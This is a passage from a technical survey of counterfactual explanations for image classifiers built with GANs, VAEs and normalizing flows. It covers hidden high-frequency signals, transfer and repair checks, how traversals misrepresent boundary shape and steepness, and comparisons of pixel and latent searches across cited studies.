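Drawing the texture gives the lowest total loss, so a generator that can learn to draw it should do so. If the texture is too difficult to draw, adding the hidden signal instead gives a lower total loss than just leaving the texture out. The discriminator could penalise the signal, since x₃ is zero in every real image, but Schwarz and colleagues found that discriminators give poor feedback on weak patterns.

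A traversal through this generator might follow g(z) = (z, 0, 0.1z), which gives a logit of 3z. The viewer sees the shape fade from z = 1 until the prediction flips at z = 0, but two thirds of the change in the logit comes from x₃. An earlier generator, g(z) = (z, 0.5z, 0), varied real texture along with shape and also gave a logit of 3z. We therefore cannot tell from the classifier's outputs whether a generator varies real texture or substitutes x₃ for it.

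### Progressive exaggeration and cycle consistency

Progressive exaggeration, which Singla and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the generator a more direct incentive to change the classifier's output. As in other methods that give the generator the requested output as an extra input, the user asks for a probability α and raises it in steps. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, build on this method and describe its losses. For an altered image x̄, the classifier term is

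$$-\alpha\log f(\bar x) - (1-\alpha)\log(1-f(\bar x))$$

where f is the classifier's probability for the target class. The term is smallest when f(x̄) = α. Two further terms require the generator to reproduce the photograph when α equals its original score, and to recover the photograph from x̄ when given that original score again. A discriminator encourages realistic images.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that access to the classifier's signal makes their model support fidelity "by design". This is true of the classifier's score, since training rewards images that receive the requested probability. But that reward doesn't depend on what a person sees, so visible and hidden changes that produce the same probability earn the same reward.

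The requirement to recover the original photograph is called cycle consistency, and there is direct evidence that it encourages hidden signals. Chu and colleagues (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, a model that translates between two kinds of image. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. The cycle-consistency loss is

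$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

A map leaves out most of what is in an aerial photograph, so many photographs could correspond to the same map. G can recover the right one only if the map contains extra information. Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN hides this information in a nearly imperceptible high-frequency signal, although the hope was that the visible content of the generated image would carry it. They compare this to an adversarial attack, because F learns to make tiny changes to a map that cause G to output a particular photograph.

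The same pressure exists when a generator removes someone's glasses to make a face look younger. It must later restore the same glasses, so the face without glasses has to contain some record of their shape and colour. The classifier under study may respond to that record. Chu and colleagues did not study explanations of classifiers, so their experiment shows that training can produce hidden signals but not how often those signals flip a classifier's decision.

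Their result is compatible with the evidence that generators reproduce high frequencies poorly. A generator that reproduces the texture of real cloth poorly may still produce a faint pattern that another network can detect, because that pattern doesn't have to resemble anything in a photograph.

DISSECT's main addition, a set of controls each meant to represent a different concept, carries a similar risk. For a skin-cancer classifier, one control might change the lesion's border and another might add the surgical markings that doctors sometimes draw on skin. Several distinct paths to a flip could reveal a dependence on the markings that a single path would miss. To keep the controls distinct, Ghandeharioun and colleagues train another network to identify which control was used from the images before and after a change, and they reward the generator when this network succeeds. But a faint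 label hidden in the image would let the network succeed just as well, even if a person could not see any difference between the controls.

### Adversarial changes inside StyleGAN2's range

A search through a generator trained without the classifier can also find images that flip the prediction without looking like the target class. Zaher and colleagues compared five search methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, using a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifiers. All the resulting images were within the generator's range.

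To check whether a flipped image had moved towards its new class, they calculated a semantic margin from the internal features of a separate network trained to resist adversarial changes. The margin is the image's average distance to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class, minus its average distance to the 16 nearest inside it. For example, an image of a cat that the classifier now labels a dog has a positive margin if it is closer to real dogs than to other animals.

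They also measured realism with FID and robust FID, which is the same calculation using a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Lower is better for both.

| Search method | Flip rate | Semantic margin | FID | Robust FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE: gradient steps with a penalty on pixel distance | 98% | −0.48 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| Plain gradient steps | 92% | −0.14 | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| Gradient corrected for pixel distance | 96% | 0.03 | 12.9 | 37.8 |
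| Gradient corrected using the classifier's features | 94% | 0.05 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics | 95% | 0.74 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

The methods have nearly the same flip rates but produce very different images. REVISE flipped the most predictions, yet its images were on average closer to animals outside the target class than to those inside it. Ordinary FID also understated the differences. The last two methods scored 12.7 and 8.3 on ordinary FID, but 28.3 and 9.1 on the robust version.

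Many of these failures are probably visible. REVISE's images had an LPIPS distance of 0.85 from the originals, compared with 0.24 for Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, and Zaher and colleagues report that plain gradient steps sometimes produced distorted faces and misaligned eyes. A person might well notice that something had changed but see no reason for the new label. The results are strong evidence that staying inside a generator's range does not prevent adversarial changes, but weaker evidence about how often those changes are imperceptible.

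Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics is Zaher and colleagues' own method. A geodesic is the shortest path under a given measure of distance, and here the measure comes from the features of a robust network. The search starts with two codes, one for the original photograph and one for a real image of the target class, such as a dog. It places intermediate codes on a straight line between them and adjusts these to reduce

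$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\bigl\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\|^2$$

where T is the number of steps, h_k gives the features of the robust network's kth selected layer, and w_k is that layer's weight. Squaring the differences favours gradual change, since two steps of length 1 add 2 to the sum and one step of length 2 adds 4.

After 200 rounds, the search also adjusts the final code. For another 300 rounds, it reduces E together with a classification loss whose weight gradually increases. At regular intervals, it selects from the images on the path that the classifier already labels "dog" the one closest to the original, makes that the new end and fills in the shortened path. The result depends little on which dog the search starts with. When Zaher and colleagues used 15 different dogs for each cat, the resulting images differed from one another about a fifth as much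 as random dog pictures do.

The method clearly produced better images, though the evaluation probably favours it. Zaher and colleagues calculated the semantic margin with a different network, but both networks had been trained to resist adversarial changes and are likely to respond to similar features.

Zaher and colleagues also say that their measure penalizes adversarial changes. This fits their results for the other methods, whose images were much farther from the originals by a similar measure (2.70 for REVISE and 0.31 for their own method). But a change that does not alter the robust network's features adds nothing to E, even if it flips the classifier's decision, so the measure alone cannot exclude a truly invisible change. Starting from a real dog is probably an important safeguard, and Zaher and colleagues call this choice critical.

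A better image is not necessarily a more faithful explanation. REVISE did flip the classifiers' predictions, so they do respond to changes that have little to do with dogs. Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics finds a more plausible route across the same classifier's boundary, and its images don't show those weaknesses. They suit someone who wants to know which recognisable changes are enough to flip a prediction, but a person who sees only these images may think the classifier is more reliable than it is.

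### Does the flip transfer to another classifier?

One way to detect a hidden signal is to show the altered image to a second classifier. Bender and colleagues train the second classifier to imitate the first, but start it from different random weights. They report the share of flips that also occur in the second classifier, and the share of all photographs that flip in both. If a method flips 100 of 200 photographs and 90 of those also flip in the second classifier, the shares are 90% and 45%. Both are needed because the first share can be high even when a method flips very few photographs.

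The three-pixel example shows what this check can detect. Training leaves the third weight at its random initial value. Suppose the two classifiers have learned the same weights for shape and texture, but the third weight is 20 in the first and 5 in the second. Changing the real image (1, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5, −0.16) lowers the first classifier's logit from 3 to −0.2 but lowers the second's only to 2.2, so the flip does not transfer.

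Changing the texture from 0.5 to −0.3 also gives a logit of −0.2, and here both classifiers flip because both learned the texture weight from the data. If the texture is too fine for a person to see, the flip still passes the check. Passing is therefore evidence that a flip does not depend on something peculiar to one network's weights, but it does not show that the visible change caused the flip.

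A failed check is mainly a reason not to describe the change as a general property of the class. The first classifier still changed its prediction, and whoever is responsible for it may need to know about its peculiarities.

Bender and colleagues applied the check to explanations from diffusion models rather than GANs. With their own method, 84.3% of flips transferred for squares, 82.7% for blond hair and 61.7% for tissue slides. Two older methods, ACE and FastDiME, flipped both classifiers on at most 6.9% of the images of squares.

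The results for blond hair show why a high transfer rate can mislead. SCE, the strongest of the methods that follow the classifier's gradient, had a transfer rate of 96.5%, well above the 82.7% of Bender and colleagues' own method. But SCE often flipped predictions by painting masks and textures on faces, which no longer looked natural. Bender and colleagues warn that a universal adversarial pattern, which fools every classifier trained on the same data, would pass the transfer check. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs should often pass too, since different classifiers can learn them from the same images.

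Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to how much of the classifier's error disappears after retraining on the counterfactuals. They measure this on real photographs, balanced so that the false cue no longer predicts the class. On blond hair, SCE did worse on this test than their method, although SCE's figure comes from a single run.

Their claim that this test is immune to hidden changes, because the classifier learns nothing from such changes, is probably too strong. Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which only tiny changes matched the labels, and it still learned to classify real photographs. Still, the repair test is harder to pass by accident than the transfer check, because the classifier has to improve on photographs that no generator has altered.

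People still need to look at the images, including the failures. Bender and colleagues picked 16 photographs of faces at random and published every attempt by every method. In these images, two of the older methods flipped most predictions through faint, low-contrast changes. The researchers acknowledge that there is still no blinded study in which people judge unfiltered images without knowing which method made them.

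A researcher can also apply only the visible change to the starting image and run the classifier again. In the traversal g(z) = (z, 0, 0.1z), moving from z = 1 to z = −0.1 flips the prediction, with the logit falling from 3 to −0.3. Changing only the visible shape gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which has a logit of 1.9, so the shape alone does not cause the flip. With photographs, the researcher could smooth the difference between two frames before adding it to the first. Smoothing removes most high-frequency signals, but it also removes any real fine texture the generator drew correctly. If the prediction still flips, the fine detail was not needed. If it no longer flips, the researcher still has to find out whether the missing detail was a hidden signal or a real texture.

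## What a traversal sequence shows about the shape of the boundary

A flip locates one point on the decision boundary. Researchers use whole sequences to try to learn which classes border one another, how often and how sharply the prediction changes, and how far away the boundary is. Such sequences have exposed real faults in classifiers. But some of what looks like the shape of the boundary comes from the path the generated images follow through pixel space, or from how the generator's latent codes are assigned to images.

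### Digits and hair colour

In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) trained a VAE with a 100-dimensional latent space on the MNIST digits and followed a digit classifier's gradient through that space. On a path from 5 to 7, the classifier predicted 8 before it predicted 7, although the images it labelled 8 already looked like a 7 to a person. On a path from 1 towards 2, a slight smudge was enough for the classifier to predict 8. On a path from 7 to 6, the classifier labelled an apparent 0 as a 6.

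Each of these images is a mistake that a developer can examine. Joshi and colleagues attribute the detours through 8 to a bias in the classifier, which is plausible, but the VAE may have contributed. VAEs blur images, which can fill in the gaps that distinguish a 7 or a 1 from an 8. Blurring real 7s by a similar amount and running the classifier on them would help separate the two explanations.

Their evidence on hair colour is stronger because it covers many faces and compares two classifiers that distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA photographs. The ordinary classifier learned from all the photographs with either hair colour. For the biased classifier, the researchers chose training photographs of only black-haired men and blond women. On the same validation photographs, the ordinary classifier was 99.3% accurate and the biased one was 91.6% accurate.

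Joshi and colleagues then made counterfactuals with the opposite hair colour and used another network to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. They had adjusted this network so that its error rates were the same for black-haired and blond people. The table gives the share of counterfactuals in which apparent gender changed.

| Starting face | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on biased data |
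|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 0.455 | 0.772 |
| Black-haired women | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Blond men | 0.143 | 0.148 |
| Blond women | 0.048 | 0.502 |
| All | 0.170 | 0.432 |

The share rose sharply only for black-haired men and blond women, whose gender did not match the target hair colour in the biased data. This is good evidence that the biased classifier relies on gender. If its boundary were simply farther away, the longer path would change more of everything, including gender, and the share should have risen in all four groups. The generator was the same for both classifiers, so it cannot explain the difference on its own.

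The ordinary classifier's 0.170 is harder to interpret because the classifier may rely on gender a little, or the VAE may have learned to change hair colour and gender together. The high share for black-haired men fits either explanation. Comparing two classifiers through one generator is therefore more informative than a single share, but it shows which cues change at the crossing rather than the boundary's shape.

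### Searching for boundary images with StyleGAN

In software testing, researchers look for inputs at which a program's behaviour changes. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, do this for image classifiers with a tool called Mimicry. It works as follows:

1. A StyleGAN that takes the desired class as an input generates a starting image, and Mimicry keeps it if the classifier agrees with the class.
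2. Mimicry takes the class with the second-highest probability as the target and generates an image of that class.
3. It mixes the two codes layer by layer. The early layers control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones mainly colour.
4. An evolutionary search adjusts the weight of each layer until the two highest class probabilities are nearly equal. The target class may change during the search.

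With a limit of 15,000 predictions per image, Mimicry usually came closer to an exact tie than two earlier tools, DeepJanus and Sinvad. On MNIST, its advantage over Sinvad was not statistically significant.

Weißl and colleagues also calculated an escape ratio, the share of final images whose starting class was no longer among the two most probable. They asked about 20 people per dataset which classes they could recognise in ten of Mimicry's images. The table gives the share of answers that named any class in the dataset and the share that named one of the two classes at the boundary.

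| Dataset | Any class recognised | One of the two boundary classes recognised | Escape ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.5% | 88.2% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 94.4% | 69.7% | 0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 86.5% | 56.5% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 55.9% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71.1% | 25.2% | 7% |

On ImageNet, the classifier was nearly undecided between two classes, but people mostly recognised neither in the images. The images lie near the classifier's boundary but don't show what a person would consider an intermediate case between, for example, a hen and an ostrich. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few images and judges, but the difference between MNIST and ImageNet is large.

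Weißl and colleagues calculate another measure, "boundary distance", from the class probabilities, as the distance between the classifier's output and a perfect tie. The name can mislead, because the calculation does not involve pixels. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image a logit of 0.4, so the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 and the distance from a tie is 0.14. Multiplying the classifier's logits by ten raises that distance to 0.68 without changing any predicted class or moving the boundary. A value near zero means that the output is close to a tie, but a larger value does not show how much the image would have to change to reach one.

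### Where the class changes, and in what order

The most reliable finding from a traversal sequence is where the class changes. If two neighbouring frames have different labels, a researcher can generate the image at the code halfway between them, keep the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the interval to 1/1,024 of the original step. If the generator and classifier are both continuous, this produces an image very close to a boundary point.

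The order in which classes appear along a path is less informative. Weißl and colleagues suggest that a classifier's region for 8 probably does not border its region for 7, but in *xGEMs* the predicted class on the path from 5 to 7 changed from 8 to 7. The two studies used different classifiers, so both could be right. A third class might also have occupied a short stretch of the path between two frames, which smaller steps would reveal.

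Even with very small steps, the order in which classes appear depends on the path. Take images with two pixels and a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest of three centres: A at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2). Its boundaries are all straight lines. A generator that produces the images (t, 0) goes directly from A to B as t rises from −1 to 1. A generator that produces (t, 2 − 2t²) starts and ends at the same two images but passes through C.

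When an 8 appears on a path from a 5 to a 7, the classifier assigns some generated images on that path to 8, but the region for 8 does not necessarily separate the regions for 5 and 7. The same is true of the zeros that appeared on the paths from 9 to 2 and from 9 to 6 in the early work by Liu and colleagues.

### The number of crossings and the curvature of the boundary

A traversal can cross a flat boundary twice if its path through image space bends, so a prediction that changes and then changes back does not show that the boundary is curved or that a class occupies two separate regions. Suppose the logit is f(x) = x₂ − 1, so that the boundary is the straight line x₂ = 1, and the generator produces the images (t, t²). The logit along the traversal is then t² − 1, which is 3 at t = −2, negative between t = −1 and t = 1, and 3 again at t = 2.

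Joshi and colleagues drew a similar combination, a straight boundary and a parabolic data manifold, to illustrate how their method differs from an adversarial search. It also illustrates why a traversal has difficulty measuring curvature. Let γ(t) = g(z(t)) be the generated image at position t, with dots for its derivatives, and let H be the matrix of the classifier's second derivatives. For a smooth classifier and path,

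$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2} f(\gamma(t)) = \dot\gamma^\top H\,\dot\gamma + \nabla f\cdot\ddot\gamma$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the classifier's function, and the second from how the path bends and changes speed. In the example, H is zero, so the first term is zero and the second is 2. The sequence of logits gives only the sum of the two terms.

To check whether the path is responsible for a repeated crossing, a researcher can blend the first and last images pixel by pixel and run the classifier on the blends. The blends form a straight line in pixel space, which can cross a flat boundary at most once, so two crossings would prove that the boundary is not flat. In this example, the blend runs from (−2, 4) to (2, 4), and the logit is 3 throughout. Blended photographs rarely look natural, which makes them less useful for explaining a prediction but does not affect this test.

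The same blend also shows that its two ends lie in one connected region of pixel space assigned to a single class, because every image along it has the same label. In general, a path without a change of label proves that its ends are connected, provided no brief change occurs between frames. If the label changes and then changes back, the ends may still be connected by another path that stays within the class.

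A single crossing does not show that a boundary is flat. If f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, the boundary is a circle, and the path (t, 0) from t = 0 to t = 2 crosses it once. A sequence can also miss a pair of crossings between frames. If the logit along the path is t² − 0.01, it is positive in frames at t = −0.25 and t = 0.25, but the prediction changes twice between them.

A map of predictions in latent space can mislead for the same reason. With the generator g(z) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²), a researcher who plots the predicted class against z₁ and z₂ would see the boundary as the parabola z₂ = 1 − z₁², although in image space it is the straight line x₂ = 1.

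### Why steepness depends on the code

Suppose the logit along a path is 2 − 4t. The prediction flips at t = 0.5, where the logit has a slope of −4. Relabeling the codes with t = s² keeps the same images in the same order, but the logit becomes 2 − 4s². The flip now occurs at s ≈ 0.71, where the slope is −8s ≈ −5.66.

Equal steps also give different impressions, as these logits show.

| Position along the code | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
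|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in t | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Steps in s | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | −0.25 | −2 |

The same classifier, over the same set of images, seems to respond evenly when the traversal takes steps in t, but slowly at first and then abruptly when it takes steps in s.

Training assigns latent codes more or less arbitrarily. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* with data on gene activity in cells. Retraining a model from scratch produced similar clusters of cells, but the straight-line distances between the clusters' codes changed considerably. A slope measured per unit of latent code therefore has no fixed meaning, even for generators that fit the data equally well.

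How much this matters depends on the generator. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in the image manifolds it studied, so straight lines in latent space were close to the shortest paths between images, but it tested only VAEs trained on CelebA and SVHN. *Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion* (2022) reports that only a few latent directions change a GAN's images significantly, so steps of the same size in different directions can have very different effects. According to *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025), even state-of-the-art image generators often produce abrupt changes during interpolation between latent codes, so a sudden drop in the logit may only reflect a sudden change in the image.

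### Measuring the path in image space

The remedy is to measure how far the images move instead of how far the code moves. The simplest way is to add up the pixel distances between neighbouring frames. As the steps become smaller, the sum approaches

$$L = \int \sqrt{\dot z^\top J^\top J\,\dot z}\;dt$$

where J is the generator's Jacobian and ż is the rate at which the code changes. The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, because it transfers the measure of distance between images back to the latent space. The logit's slope per unit of image distance is then

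$$\frac{\dot z^\top J^\top \nabla f}{\sqrt{\dot z^\top J^\top J\,\dot z}}$$

Relabelling the codes multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, suppose the image moves 8 units of pixel distance for each unit of t. The slope per unit of pixel distance is −4/8 = −0.5. With t = s², the image moves 16s ≈ 11.31 units for each unit of s at the crossing, and −5.66/11.31 is also −0.5. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) states more generally that smooth relabelling does not change the length of a latent curve measured in this way.

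Syrota and colleagues proved that this also holds across retrained models, for angles, volumes and shortest paths as well as lengths. Their theorem assumes that both models have the same image distribution and the same range, that no two codes give the same image, and that the Jacobian has full rank. Two trained image generators will not have exactly the same range, and a VAE may give the same image for different codes. The theorem therefore deals with the arbitrary way each model assigns codes to images, but not with differences in which images two generators can produce.

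The pullback metric can also guide the choice of path. With the correction that multiplies the latent gradient by the inverse of JᵀJ, the path through image space no longer depends on the choice of latent coordinates, in the limit of small steps. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related method. Its metric also includes the VAE's uncertainty, which makes paths through regions without training data count as longer. In a constructed example with a hole in the data, plain gradient steps went through the hole, while the corrected paths tended to avoid it. The paper's tests on real data used tables of income and credit records, so they don't show how well the method works on images.

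This leaves open which measure of image distance to use. Pixel distance is the usual default, but *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) describes it as a highly questionable measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. In a 28-by-28-pixel picture with one-pixel-wide stripes alternating between −1 and +1, shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 2. The resulting distance is 56, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 gives a distance of only 2.8. If both changes lower the logit by 1, the classifier seems 20 times as sensitive to brightness as to the shift. That is correct per unit of pixel distance, but it is a poor measure of sensitivity to changes that people notice.

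*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) therefore uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that StyleGAN-based explanations also use. Zaher and colleagues use the features of a network trained to resist adversarial changes. A slope can then depend on what these networks detect. Pegios and colleagues offer the features of the classifier under study as another option. Those features suit a search for smooth paths, but they measure steepness poorly. If the logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, with weights w, its slope per unit of feature distance cannot exceed the length of w. A sudden jump in the features would increase the measured distance along with any change in the logit, so the plot could look gentle.

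Even with a good measure, steepness is a property of the logit rather than of the boundary. Multiplying the logit by ten makes every slope ten times as steep without moving the boundary. Steepness can still help compare how sharply two classifiers' confidence changes, as long as both are tested on the same images with the same measure.

### How far away the boundary is

Joshi and colleagues plotted the classifier's confidence against image distance instead of latent distance, so relabelling the codes does not affect their curves. For about 4,000 faces, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each path and recorded its steepness and the distance at which confidence is one half. For two hair-colour classifiers, a ResNet and a smaller CNN, the curves usually became steeper as training continued. In one example where the two had comparable accuracy, the smaller CNN's counterfactual was closer to the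 starting image than the ResNet's.

A crossing at a certain distance proves only that the boundary is no farther away than that. As the three-pixel example showed, the boundary may be much closer in a direction in which the generator cannot change the image.

For the same reason, comparing two classifiers by traversal can rank their robustness in the wrong order. If a traversal starts at (1, 0) and the generator changes only x₁, a classifier with the logit x₁ flips after a distance of 1, and one with the logit x₁ + 10x₂ + 1 flips after a distance of 2. The second classifier seems harder to flip, but its boundary is only 0.20 from the starting image, compared with 1 for the first. A traversal can therefore show that a classifier is fragile, but a long path is weak evidence that it is robust.

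### Crossings between separate classes

A path between two classes may also have to cross a gap in the data manifold, as in the earlier example of birds and cats. Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested this by training a GAN on 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms. The GAN produced faces, bedrooms, and mixtures of the two.

Other generators have the same difficulty. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) covers continuous generators whose latent codes come from fewer normal distributions than the data has separate pieces. If the pieces are far enough apart relative to the noise, such a generator must give appreciable probability to some images that are unlikely in the real data. The argument also applies to normalizing flows, so having as many latent dimensions as pixels does not solve the problem.

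Tanielian and colleagues found that GANs tend to cross these gaps quickly, because during training a generator reduces the number of unrealistic samples by making its output change as fast as possible between classes. When they ranked generated MNIST digits by how fast the image changes with the latent code, the top-ranked digits included shapes resembling both a 0 and a 6. Discarding the top 20% raised the share of generated digits that resembled real ones from 91.2% to 93.3%. Giving the generator the class as an input reduces the problem, but a single class can also consist of separate groups with gaps between them.

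The generator affects how sharp a boundary looks. Suppose real images have only the values −2 and +2, as in the earlier example by Khayatkhoei and colleagues, and let the generator be g(z) = 2 tanh(5z). As z rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the image changes from −1.97 to 1.97. For a classifier with the logit f(x) = x, the logit's slope at the boundary is 10 per unit of code but only 1 per unit of image distance. The boundary looks sharp when the logit is plotted against the code because the generator changes the image quickly there.

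The crossing's position in latent space is also misleading. A classifier with the logit x − c labels all the real images correctly for any c between −2 and 2. Changing c from 0 to 1.5 moves the boundary three quarters of the way towards the images at +2, but the point where the label flips moves only from z = 0 to z ≈ 0.19, which seems like a small shift. Measured by distance between images, the margin for the images at +2 is now only 0.5.

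A crossing in the gap between two classes shows where the classifier puts its boundary, and the boundary's distance from the training data can matter if real images vary more than that data did. But the training labels do not determine where in the gap the boundary should be, so equally accurate classifiers can put it in different places. The visible change at the point where the prediction changes may be a stage in the generator's transition from one class to the other, such as a half-formed loop between a 0 and a 6, rather than a cue the classifier uses to distinguish real digits.

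A more realistic generator cannot remove a gap in the data. Khayatkhoei and colleagues propose using several generators, each of which can learn one group. This avoids the mixtures, but a sequence from one group to another then has to jump across the gap. The images on either side of the jump can still show that the boundary lies somewhere between them, but not where.

Whether the classes are separate depends on the data. Khayatkhoei and colleagues assume separation without verifying it, and mention that some 4s and 9s in MNIST may be exceptions. Many people have brown hair, which lies between black and blond, so a path from one to the other could cross the boundary at a realistic face. But Joshi and colleagues trained their classifiers only on black and blond hair, so the labels did not determine which shade of brown should flip the prediction.

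## How explanations with and without a generator differ

An explanation is restricted if it can use only images that a generator can produce, as a latent traversal does, and unrestricted if it can change pixels freely. The usual unrestricted method is a gradient search, which calculates how each pixel affects the target class's score, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats until the prediction flips. Running this search and a latent search on the same photographs with the same classifier shows how much the generator contributes to the result.

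### The same photographs, searched in two ways

Dombrowski and colleagues made this comparison to test their theory that latent gradient steps through a normalizing flow suppress changes perpendicular to the data manifold. They turned fours into nines on MNIST, other hair colours into blond on CelebA, and healthy chest X-rays into X-rays with an enlarged heart on CheXpert. The classifiers were CNNs with test accuracies of 99%, 94% and 86%. Each search ran until the target class reached a probability of 0.99, so the final images lie past the boundary. They also studied a network that counts pedestrians in video frames from a shopping mall, and searched for changes that would raise or lower the count.

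The latent search closed the gap at the top of a four to make the loop of a nine, and kept the stroke width and slant. On faces it mainly changed the hair, and on X-rays it brightened the centre, which made the heart look larger. The pixel search added what looks like unstructured noise. The table gives the average distance between each final image and its starting image, in pixel space and in the flow's latent space.

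| Images | Pixel distance, pixel search | Pixel distance, latent search | Latent distance, pixel search | Latent distance, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.54 | 4.82 | 41.86 | 35.26 |
| CelebA | 2.84 | 19.10 | 473.72 | 138.35 |
| CheXpert | 1.59 | 13.69 | 355.50 | 64.90 |
| Mall, fewer people | 1.34 | 10.98 | 160.53 | 78.56 |
| Mall, more people | 1.33 | 15.90 | 142.50 | 116.85 |

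In pixel space, the latent search moved the X-rays 8.6 times as far as the pixel search did, so anyone who judged the distance to the boundary by the latent search alone would greatly overestimate it. In latent space, the pixel search moves images farther. On MNIST, the pixel search moved a four 41.86 units from its starting point, while its average distance to all the fours was 42.12. The noise added by the pixel search therefore changes a four's code in the flow about as much as replacing the image with another four would.

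The three-pixel example shows the same pattern. With the flow g(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0.01z₃), the boundary crossing nearest to (1, 0.5, 0) in pixel space is 0.147 away, but it is 14.4 away in latent space because changing x₃ by 0.144 requires changing z₃ by 14.4. The nearest crossing on the data manifold is about 0.73 away in both spaces. A large latent distance is therefore good evidence that the pixel search left the region where the flow assigns high probability density, but it does not measure how visible the change is.

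Dombrowski and colleagues confirmed this departure using data on a manifold they knew exactly, a helix in three-dimensional space. They ran 1,000 successful searches of each kind. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 after the direct search and 0.01 after the latent search.

They also trained support vector machines (SVMs), a simpler kind of classifier, on the same images. The SVMs assigned the latent-search images to the target class significantly more often than the pixel-search images, so the latent search had changed properties that other classifiers use too. This evidence is weakest for X-rays, where the SVM correctly classified only 70% of ordinary test images, compared with 92% on MNIST and 85% on CelebA.

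In the mall frames, when the pixel search raised the count, the network marked heads where nobody was standing. When it lowered the count, the network missed people who were still clearly visible. A second, slightly larger counting network did not make these errors. The latent search instead added people at the edges of the frame or in dark areas, or replaced people with floor tiles, and the two networks gave similar counts.

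The GAN's starting copies were less accurate than the flow's. One copy of a face failed to reproduce a raised arm, and the backgrounds changed more during the search. Dombrowski and colleagues also used a StyleGAN to produce faces 1,024 pixels wide, but shrank them to 64 pixels before passing them to the classifier. The shrinking removed most of the fine detail in skin and hair that is visible in the large pictures, so that detail can hardly have caused the change in the classifier's prediction.

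### Mistakes inside and outside a learned manifold

When a latent search turns a four into a nine, the classifier's prediction should change. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked instead for realistic images that the classifier misclassifies. They trained a separate generator for each class, a combination of a VAE and a GAN, so that moving through the latent space should leave the true class the same and any change in prediction would be a mistake.

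They compared these mistakes with ordinary adversarial examples, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made one dataset by randomly shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold exactly. The closest image they found on the manifold to each adversarial example was almost always the original letter, so the adversarial changes had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image using the directions to its 50 nearest neighbours.

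Random noise would give nearly the same result. On average, a random change to a 784-pixel image has only 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length in any 50 chosen directions, so the part perpendicular to them has about 97% of the total length. The right angle shows that nothing in the pixel search favours realistic images, but it is not evidence that the classifier's boundary has an unusual shape.

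Stutz and colleagues searched for mistakes on the manifold with a latent attack, which changed each number in a ten-number code by at most 0.3. They found that removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover could flip the classifier's prediction. These flips were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, test error fell and the latent attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the pixel attack barely changed. A classifier can therefore get better at handling realistic variations of an image while remaining about as easy to fool with pixel noise.

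How well this works depends on the generator. Stutz and colleagues concede that some of their generated characters were off the true manifold and that most of the altered CelebA faces were not very realistic. Training classifiers on the mistakes they had found improved accuracy a lot on the typefaces, less on EMNIST, and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothing were harder to model.

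### Plausible and faithful counterfactuals

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show with a single handwritten 9 how different the counterfactuals for one classifier can be. They trained a simple network on MNIST to over 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn the 9 into a 7:

- A pixel search with a penalty on distance produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9.
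- A search that repeatedly changes the most influential pixels produced what looks like an adversarial example.
- REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, produced something much more like a 7.

The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so checking whether the prediction flips cannot show which one best explains the network.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose two standards. A counterfactual x′ for the target class y is plausible if it could be a draw from the true distribution of images in that class, p(x|y). It is faithful if it could be a draw from p_θ(x|y), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class. An ordinary classifier does not come with such a distribution, so they construct one from its logits. They begin with a random image and repeat the step

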